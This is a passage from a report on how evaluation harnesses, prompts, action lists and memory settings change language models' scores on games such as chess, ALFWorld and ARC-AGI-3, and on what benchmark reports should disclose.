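Recent chess tests still differ widely in the information they give the model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gives Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite the FEN and a full list of legal moves. One of its prompts, optimised by software, tells the model to reply with a move and no reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) does nearly the opposite. The prompt contains the FEN, no list, and an instruction to work through the problem carefully. The model can use up to a million tokens for its reply. The benchmark has 100 new positions, each with one best move. In December 2025, the best model found fewer than 40% of these moves. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the two best got 75% right. Models scored on average 5.4 points lower on the humans' sample than on the full set, so the sample was somewhat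 harder.

In October 2026, Epoch AI changed the harness after an outside audit. Several Claude configurations had often used up their tokens without submitting a move. The new version prompts a model to continue if its reply is cut off, and to answer immediately if it uses up the full token budget. Epoch AI reran every model it could and found broadly similar scores, but it no longer shows the old scores because the two versions are not exactly comparable.

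A high rating can also come from a component other than the language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a system in which a small language model reads the output of a chess engine's neural network, then writes a move and the reasons for it. Queen is rated 2697, and the engine network alone is rated 2987. Without the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. That rating doesn't show how well a language model of this size could play, because this one had learned to depend on the network.

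## Testing models that were trained inside one wrapper

A model trained on a game can learn to depend on its wrapper, just as Queen's language model learned to depend on a chess network. In *reinforcement learning*, a model plays many episodes and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned a reward. To earn a reward, the model has to choose a good action and write it in the form the wrapper accepts. Training improves both skills, and the final score doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from playing the game better.

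An experimenter can test a model that was trained inside one wrapper by changing the wrapper and keeping the game the same. The experimenter also has to run this test on the untrained model, because the new wrapper may be easier or harder for any model.

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, ran an early test of this kind on BabyAI and a household text game. They wrote the same information in four layouts: separate lines, the same lines reordered, tagged sections, and ordinary prose. In the household game, two small models succeeded more than 90% of the time with their training layout, but models trained on one layout did markedly worse with the others. Aissi and colleagues call this *prompt overfitting*, and they reduced it by also training the model to represent the same situation similarly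 in every layout.

### Renamed and merged tools in ALFWorld

Kim and colleagues changed the commands instead of the layout. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks with each of the three prompts they had used for untrained models, which ranged from short tool descriptions to rich ones. They then tested the models on 274 other tasks, with the original tools and with the renamed and merged versions. The same move looks like this in each:

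```
Original:  Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
Renamed:   NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
Merged:    ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The test prompt described whichever tools were in use, so the model could have read how to call them.

Kim and colleagues used two training methods. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task eight times, and each attempt gets a grade:

grade = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

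Every action in an attempt receives the attempt's grade, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive move. GiGPO, introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), adds a second grade for individual actions. It finds states that several attempts reached and compares the results that followed each action taken there.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 7-billion-parameter model completed. The last column shows how much of the gain from training remained with the merged tools, calculated from these scores and the untrained model's.

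| Training method and prompt | Original tools | Renamed | Merged | Gain kept after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, short descriptions | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 | −22% |
| GRPO, valid tool names added | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 | 62% |
| GRPO, rich descriptions and carried item added | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 | 35% |
| GiGPO, short descriptions | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 | 27% |
| GiGPO, valid tool names added | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 | 17% |
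| GiGPO, rich descriptions and carried item added | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 | 58% |

For example, training with GiGPO and short descriptions raised the score with the original tools from 7.4% to 81.0%, a gain of 73.6 points. With the merged tools, the trained model scored 33.2% and the untrained model 13.5%, a difference of 19.7 points, or 27% of the original gain. The model trained with GRPO and short descriptions did worse with the merged tools than the untrained model.

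New names alone hardly affected the 7-billion-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter model was less robust. When it had been trained with GRPO and short descriptions, new names lowered its score from 56.0% to 19.7%. Merging the tools changes the structure of a call as well as its name, which may explain why it hurt the larger model more than renaming did.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the GiGPO models' calls by type of error. With the merged tools, 81.2% of the calls from the model trained with short descriptions were malformed. For example, it wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`, but neither version had a tool with that name. The call names a real place and its intention is clear, so the model may still have known a good deal about the task. A wrapper that translated such calls into the correct form could show how much. Only 4.3% of the calls from the model trained with rich descriptions were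 malformed. Most of its remaining errors were correctly written calls that the game rejected in its current state.

Kim and colleagues conclude that training with more informative prompts generally makes models more robust. The comparison between short and rich descriptions supports this for both methods and both model sizes. They found the same pattern in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the score of a GiGPO model trained with little help fell from 54.7% to 33.5% when the tools changed.

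Results for the middle prompt fit the conclusion less well. Adding the valid tool names gave the 7-billion-parameter GiGPO model little protection, but the GRPO model trained with them outperformed the one trained with the richest prompt. The scores are averages over three random seeds, which appear to vary the test but not the training, so a second training run might change the order of some results.

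### Adding help after training

Kim and colleagues tested whether a developer can train a model with a simple prompt and add the help later. They gave the rich prompt to models trained with short descriptions and kept the original tools.

| Model and training method | Trained and tested with short descriptions | Rich prompt added only for the test | Trained and tested with the rich prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
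| 3B, GRPO | 56.0 | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6 | 67.6 | 82.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6 | 55.4 | 77.9 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 |

Adding the rich prompt after training raised scores by at most 3.6 points. The 7-billion-parameter GiGPO model may have gained little because it had already learned most of what the descriptions contain. That can't explain the result for the GRPO model of the same size, which completed none of the tasks that require examining an object under a lamp, with or without the rich prompt's hint on how to finish them. Before training, it had completed 18.3% of them.

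Training the 3-billion-parameter GiGPO model with the rich prompt for an extra 20% of the original training budget raised its performance with that prompt from 67.6% to 75.9%, still below the 82.1% reached by the model that had used the prompt from the start.

These results complicate elicitation. If a model was not trained inside a wrapper, an experimenter can add an explanation to the prompt to find out whether missing information caused a failure. A model trained inside one wrapper may ignore the explanation, so a low score does not show that it was unable to use the information.

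### The valid-action list in published ALFWorld results

Most published ALFWorld studies list every valid command in the prompt, and the GiGPO paper includes a typical example. The model has to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. At step 7, standing at a dining table, it receives its last two observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of about 35 complete commands, such as "go to cabinet 1" and "take cup 2 from diningtable 2". The prompt also contains an instruction to reason and then choose one of the commands. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (October 2026) and *BLPO* (November 2026) use nearly the same prompt.

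With this list, GiGPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 14.8% to 90.8%. One of the trained model's games shows how the list can compensate for a reasoning error. The model picks up an egg and carries it to the microwave, but then reasons that the egg is still on the countertop. It still chooses "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" and notes that this action is available. The command works because the model is holding the egg. Without the list, it might have gone back to the countertop to look for the egg.

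A model can learn the game without the list, since Kim and colleagues' GiGPO model reached 81.0% without one. But a score of 90.8% with the list doesn't show how well the same model would play without it.

Removing the list can also change which training method looks best. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict what ALFWorld would show after an action. One version earned rewards for matching the true next observation, another for matching an observation from a different moment, and a third received rewards at random. The table shows how often each version completed a task in a single attempt.

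| Reward during training | With the valid-action list (%) | Without the list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.48 | 0.02 |
| True next observation | 37.30 | 8.95 |
| Mismatched observation | 34.55 | 14.52 |
| Random | 30.41 | 14.34 |

Correct predictions go from looking most useful to least useful when the list is removed. Without it, the first trained version failed to produce an action the game could carry out on 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for the version trained on mismatched observations. The models made 64 attempts per task, so luck during testing explains little of the difference, but repeating the training might change the order.

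This experiment shows that a researcher who tests only with the list could pick a different training method from one who tests without it. It doesn't show that training made the models depend on the list, because they had learned to predict observations rather than choose from a list, and the untrained model also failed almost completely without it.

### Training on chess with and without the legal moves

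In chess, a list of legal moves in the prompt can determine whether a model learns anything. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 19,200 puzzle positions. The reward for each move was a strong chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after it. The prompt gave the position in FEN and listed the legal moves.

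With the list, the models improved until they solved about 25 to 30% of the test puzzles, whereas a chess player rated 1800 would solve about two thirds. When Hwang and colleagues left the list out, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B learned nothing useful. The researchers take this as evidence that the models knew too little about chess to begin with. Another of their tests supports this view, because none of the models ever worked out the resulting position correctly when given a position and up to five moves.

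The training method may also have contributed. With GRPO, a model learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. If all eight attempts at a position propose illegal moves and receive the same reward, each grade is zero and the model learns nothing. The list makes it much easier to propose a legal move, so some attempts earn more than others. If this explanation is right, a model that first learned to play legally might then improve without the list.

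Hwang and colleagues tested each model with the same kind of prompt it had trained on, so their comparison combines the list's effect on learning with the help it gives during the test. Testing the list-trained model on some puzzles without the list would have separated the two.

The list of legal moves also revealed which moves gave check or checkmate, because standard chess notation marks them with "+" and "#". In one published example, "Qg7#" is the only listed move with a checkmate sign, and a trained 3-billion-parameter model chose it. However, the model's explanation placed the black king in the centre of the board when it was in the corner. The model may have recognised the mark without understanding the position. A program that plays any move marked "#" and otherwise picks at random would show how many puzzles this shortcut solves.

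Training also worked much less well when moves were written as only their starting and ending squares, as in "g1f3" instead of "Nf3". But it made little difference whether the prompt gave the position in FEN, the game so far in PGN, or both.

### The same moves in one block or many messages

One might expect *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples, to remove the effects of an awkward prompt. The forum post *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) describes a test with gpt-3.5-turbo. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3". Others split the same moves into alternating chat messages, with the opponent's moves as user messages and the model's own moves as its earlier replies.

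Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25% across the prompts that nearly always got a reply in the form of a chess move. The experimenters then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each prompt, using the best of several candidate moves as examples. The copies trained on prompts that gave the moves in a single block became very similar, so the wording of the instructions no longer made much difference. The copies trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves. They also agreed with the single-block copies less often than the original model did when it received the moves in a block.

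Fine-tuning on separate messages failed to bring out an ability the model showed with another layout. None of the fine-tuned copies matched the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves in at most about 0.25% of positions.

The post's original title was *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*. Readers objected that this claimed too much, and one proposed the current, narrower title. They pointed out that more examples or different training settings might have closed the gap, and that OpenAI's service probably adjusted only a small part of the model. The experiment used one old model and a notation it had probably seen very often, but it is still a clear example of a fine-tuned score that understates what a model can do.

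### What a trained model's score says about competence

A high score after training is good evidence that the model can play the game through the wrapper it trained with. That is enough for some purposes. Kim and colleagues point out that companies often train a small model for one fixed set of tools, and such a company has little reason to care how the model scores with other tools.

Claiming that the model has become better at the game itself requires results from a wrapper that was not used in training. If the score falls there, malformed calls suggest that the model has not adapted to the new format, while well-formed but useless actions are stronger evidence that it never learned the task well. Even after a large fall, the model may still score much higher than the untrained model, so researchers also need to compare the two.

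*Orchard* (2026) reports that coding agents solved 53.5 to 57.9% of software problems with the harness they had trained with, but only 19.0 to 28.0% with another. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) tested trained agents under four harnesses and found large gains over the untrained model under three of them and moderate gains under the fourth. These findings are compatible because *Orchard* compares a trained agent's scores across harnesses, while *OpenForgeRL* compares agents before and after training.

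Some developers now vary the harness during training so that the model cannot rely on one set of conventions. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes changing the format of tool calls and the way the harness stores or shortens the history. The design in *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) can test whether this works because it trains agents with three harnesses, keeps a fourth for testing, and runs the untrained model through all four.

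## Comparing and reporting scores from different set-ups

Published scores on the same game often come from different harnesses, and scores can differ more between harnesses than between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, are an extreme case. The first and third scores below come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The others come from *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), which also includes results from other teams.

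| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3 |
| Harnesses that the model wrote itself, high reasoning effort | 28.6 |
| Official design with two of OpenAI's settings switched on | 38.3 |
| Harnesses that the model wrote itself, extra-high effort | 41.9 |
| Codex, OpenAI's ready-made coding agent | 61.1 |
| Twin, which builds a simulation of the game in code | 93.3 |
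| Tycho, which also models the game in code | 100.0 |

The runs in these rows also differ in reasoning effort and computing used, so this is not a controlled comparison. Tycho made about 1,060 calls to the model per game, compared with 79 and 114 for the self-written harnesses. Tycho's developers had also chosen among four strategies by testing them on all 25 public games, whereas the self-written harnesses were tested on 20 games that had not influenced their design. Codex and Twin can be compared more directly because both had the same model, file access and protected workspace, although Twin used more computing.

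The scoring formula amplifies the effect of a good harness. A completed level earns 100 × (*b*/*a*)² points, where *b* is the human action count and *a* is the player's, up to a maximum of 115. Taking twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25 points, and taking more than five times as many earns nothing. Later levels count for more. A harness that helps a model remember what it has tried can help it complete more levels and waste fewer actions, both of which raise the score.

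### What the model remembers between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark despite having done well at other games, so OpenAI investigated. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

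OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI did not publish a score for either setting alone, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

The effect was even larger for a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a private set of games. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

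| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Cost | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The harness affects both the score and how much extra reasoning appears to improve it. In the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, it adds less than one, partly because the low-effort score is already near the maximum. GPT-6 Astra may need so much reasoning in the Standard harness mainly because that harness keeps discarding its earlier reasoning. The Standard results alone might therefore overstate how much reasoning the model needs to play these games.

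More spending does not explain the higher scores, since the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level.

### NetHack and Pokémon

NetHack scores can also be hard to compare, even among agents that use BALROG's code, because their prompting strategies can differ. According to BALROG's *In-Context-Learning benchmark for LLM agents*, the framework separates the prompting strategy from the model so developers can try new strategies and still evaluate models consistently. BALROG's simplest agent outputs an action without reasoning first. Others reason step by step, or propose an action and revise it repeatedly. Developers can also write their own agents.

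The choice of set-up matters in NetHack because a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, while the default history holds 16 observations. A custom agent could keep a map of every dungeon level it has visited, or include code that walks to the nearest staircase. BALROG's NetHack score depends partly on the deepest level reached, so the staircase code could raise the score without the model making better decisions. The agent would be a useful NetHack player, but its score would not be comparable with that of a model choosing each step itself.

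BALROG keeps submissions from agents that read only text in a separate folder from those that also receive images. Each entry has its own folder, named after its date and agent, with logs and a description, so readers can find out which agent played. But sorting entries by text and image input does not separate plain agents from elaborate ones. An archived copy of the leaderboard by Paglieri and colleagues also marks which entries have open code and which ones the BALROG team could reproduce. A reproduced score is more trustworthy, but two reproducible scores can still come from very different harnesses.

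Public Pokémon runs are even harder to compare. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's completion of *Pokémon FireRed* as a reason to doubt the model's low ARC-AGI-3 score, and describes the harness as vision-only. That description covers what the model saw, but not how it stored its progress, whether it wrote notes, or how many attempts it had. Pokémon is also famous, so models were probably trained on text about it.

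One reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a forum post about Claude's play, comments that the game is helpful for judging a model's abilities but lacks the statistical power of a larger test. Vision also comes up in the discussion as a major factor in how well Claude plays. If one model finishes Pokémon and another gets stuck, the cause could be planning, vision, or a map that only one harness supplies. Running both models several times in the same harness would narrow down the cause.

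### Harnesses that models wrote for themselves

Most harnesses reflect the skill of the people who built them. Lehmann and Vahdati removed much of that human contribution by asking models to write their own. They tested seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and repeated the process three times for each of these nine combinations:

1. The model received the game's documentation and a way to call itself, but no example player or advice on how to design one.
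2. Working in OpenCode, a general coding tool, it wrote a program that would play ARC-AGI-3 by calling the same model.
3. The program played five development games. The model then read the scores, logs and costs, and could rewrite any part of the code.
4. The model revised the program a second time in the same way.
5. All three versions played 20 other games, which had no influence on the design.

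The table shows average scores on those 20 games.

| Model and reasoning effort | First version | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31.3 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 |
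| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The revisions raised scores by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the others, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. A developer who reported the gain on the development games would have overstated the improvement threefold. The models never left a program unchanged, although they were allowed to. Keeping whichever version did best on the development games would have raised the average gain to 4.5 points, but Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results.

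Averages also hide large differences between harnesses written by the same model. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's three final harnesses scored 53.6, 12.7 and 19.5. The first scored 33 points higher than its original version, and the second scored 15 points lower. Lehmann and Vahdati ran the original and final versions of these two harnesses three more times and found a similar gain and a similar loss, so chance during play does not explain the changes. The same model, given the same instructions, can therefore write harnesses that make it look strong or weak.

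The researchers then swapped harnesses between models. The table combines their average scores with the differences they report for the final versions.

| Player | Own harness | Sol's harness | Sonnet's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.6 | 28.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.7 | 6.9 | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0 | 2.2 | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.4 | not run | 0.4 |

Terra and Luna still played badly in Sol's harnesses, so a better harness could not make up for their weaknesses. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2.4 in Sonnet's harnesses, and a tester who had used no others would have concluded that it could hardly play.

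The swap did not test every combination. Sonnet never played in Sol's harnesses, so its low score may reflect poor programming, poor play or both. Each combination had only one run per harness, so small differences, such as Luna's gain of 1.2 points, may be noise.

People built better harnesses than most of these models did. Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort averaged 40.0 in harnesses it built itself, but scored 100 on each of the same games in Tycho, a harness built by people. Tycho's developers had used those games to choose a strategy, and Tycho called the model far more often, so the gap does not reflect human skill alone.

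### Board games in which the harness changed the order

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares complete players, each consisting of a model and a ready-made harness. Twelve players competed in 480 three-player matches across ten strategy board games. The software listed the legal actions and played no fallback moves. A player's score is the percentage of opponents it finished ahead of, with half credit for ties. Three of the models each played in two harnesses.

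| Model | Score in OpenCode | Cost per match | Score in its other harness | Cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.6 | $14.84 | 75.4 (Codex) | $18.34 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.3 | $14.98 | 70.2 (Qwen Code) | $47.99 |
| DSV4-Pro | 54.2 | $9.52 | 60.4 (DSH) | $6.42 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Qwen3.8-Max by 17 points when both use OpenCode and by 5 when each uses its other harness. Qwen's improvement came at more than three times the cost, while DSV4-Pro did better for less money. The averages also combine opposite effects in different games. Qwen3.8-Max scored 42 points higher with Qwen Code in *The Castles of Burgundy* and 33 points lower in *Ark Nova*. However, these players faced different mixes of opponents and each played only 12 matches per game, so some of the differences may not be due to the harness.

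Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test on two of the games, *Splendor* and *7 Wonders*. Each scenario fixed the starting position, the seat and the opponents, then tried two models in two harnesses. This test produced the reversal between DSV4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash described at the start of the report:

| Model | OpenCode | Qwen Code | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
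| DSV4-Flash | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 | −27.8 to 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 33.3 | 63.9 | +30.6 | 5.6 to 52.8 |

The reversal depends on the difference between the two changes. The interval for that difference is wider, from −5.6 to 69.4, and includes zero. Most of the estimated difference comes from *7 Wonders*, where it was 50.0 points, compared with 11.1 in *Splendor*. Narrowing the interval to about 15 points either side of the estimate would take roughly 450 matches instead of 72.

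A separate 48-match test found a clearer change for one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 33.3 in *Splendor* with OpenCode and 91.7 with Qwen Code. It did better with Qwen Code in all six scenarios, but the difference does not reach the usual significance threshold after correcting for the test's four comparisons. The arena's results are a good reason to test models in more than one harness, but they do not establish a new ranking of these models.

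### Which set-up should count

Leaderboard organisers have to decide which harnesses to allow. ARC Prize originally allowed no custom harnesses on its official leaderboard and gave every model the same system prompt. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the organisation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for one task.

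In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained strategies that worked only on the first game. Model rankings based on such scores would partly reflect the engineers' knowledge of the games.

OpenAI objects that a plain harness is not neutral, because OpenAI's models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view and the official harness removed it. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products, because those scores better match real use. OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about ARC-AGI-3, so using them is different from searching for the best possible harness.

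François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if the developer did not create them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that models would then run under different settings, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

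That rule excludes a harness with strategies for particular games but allows better memory. Comparisons between companies are still in doubt. The same article compares GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3 under the new settings with 30.2 for Claude Opus 5. A fair comparison would also require running Opus 5 on the same games with Anthropic's memory features.

The 8.1-point gap between these two scores could also be due to noise. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times, its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0. If these two scores are equally noisy, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

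ARC Prize now publishes results from both its Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, and its testing policy requires a label on every score. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well each model performs with the features its maker designed. BALROG similarly separates models from strategies, so researchers can compare models under one agent, or agents with one model.

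Neither arrangement is enough to establish whether a model *could* do something. In a safety evaluation, a plain harness may lead the evaluator to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability that a determined user could bring out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 with the official harness but can reach 100, which shows how large that error can be. The evaluator therefore has reason to put serious effort into elicitation, even if the resulting score is useless for ranking models.

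Lehmann and Vahdati give another reason not to treat the harness as fixed when assessing risk, which is that a model that writes its own harness may improve the software that determines its future performance. In their experiment, GPT-6 Astra's harnesses did nearly as well as the best human-made ones, although most models' revisions did not reliably help.

Choosing the best set-up and reporting its score on the same games inflates the score. Epoch AI used to run models on one of its game benchmarks with two compaction settings and keep the better result. If the two settings were equally good and their errors independent, this would overstate the score by about 0.56 standard errors on average. Epoch AI now uses one setting for every model except the Claude Fable series, the only models it found to benefit significantly from a higher one. Its leaderboard still shows the better of the two results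 for older runs, so some old and new scores come from different procedures.

A leaderboard meant for comparing models should use the same harness for every model, or at least group scores by harness. Elicited scores, which measure what a model could do, belong in a separate column with a description of the search that produced them.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can interpret a game score only if they know what the model received and how the experimenters chose the set-up. A report should include:

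- the full prompt, with at least one complete observation
- the action menu or valid-action list, and any tools or code the model can use
- every hint, and whether it applies only to this game
- how much history the model sees, and what else it can store
- what happens after an invalid reply, and how often that occurred
- the games and seeds, and the number of runs
- how many prompts and harnesses the experimenters tried, and on which games

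GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is a good score to check against this list, because ARC Prize discloses more than most organisations do.

| Item | What ARC Prize publishes about the 99.9% |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The test code is public, but the announcement does not print the prompt |
| Actions and tools | Public configuration files specify them, and tools are off unless a file states otherwise |
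| Hints | Players receive no explicit instructions about a game's rules or goal |
| History | The harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, but ARC Prize cannot read that reasoning |
| Invalid replies | The documentation gives the accepted formats, but the announcement does not count failures |
| Games and runs | The games are private, and the score comes from one run |
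| Set-ups tried | The announcement gives scores for six effort levels in each harness, but not the number of earlier harness versions |

The formats in the fifth row come from ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent*. The harness accepts either structured data with exactly one action or ordinary text that contains the name of an available action. Counting misread replies would show whether accepting ordinary text causes errors.

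Choosing the highest of six scores probably did not inflate the 99.9% by much, because the lowest was 96.7%. The same practice matters more in the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so readers of those scores need to know the effort level as well as the harness.

Cost is also worth checking. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems below that amount. But the announcement gives costs of $17,332 to $49,791 for GPT-6 Astra's runs and doesn't explain the exception.

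The private games and hidden reasoning are harder to remedy. Keeping the games private helps prevent models from seeing them before the test, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the run. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by publishing replays of the model's moves. The replays cannot show the preserved reasoning, so outsiders can check how GPT-6 Astra played but not all the information it had.
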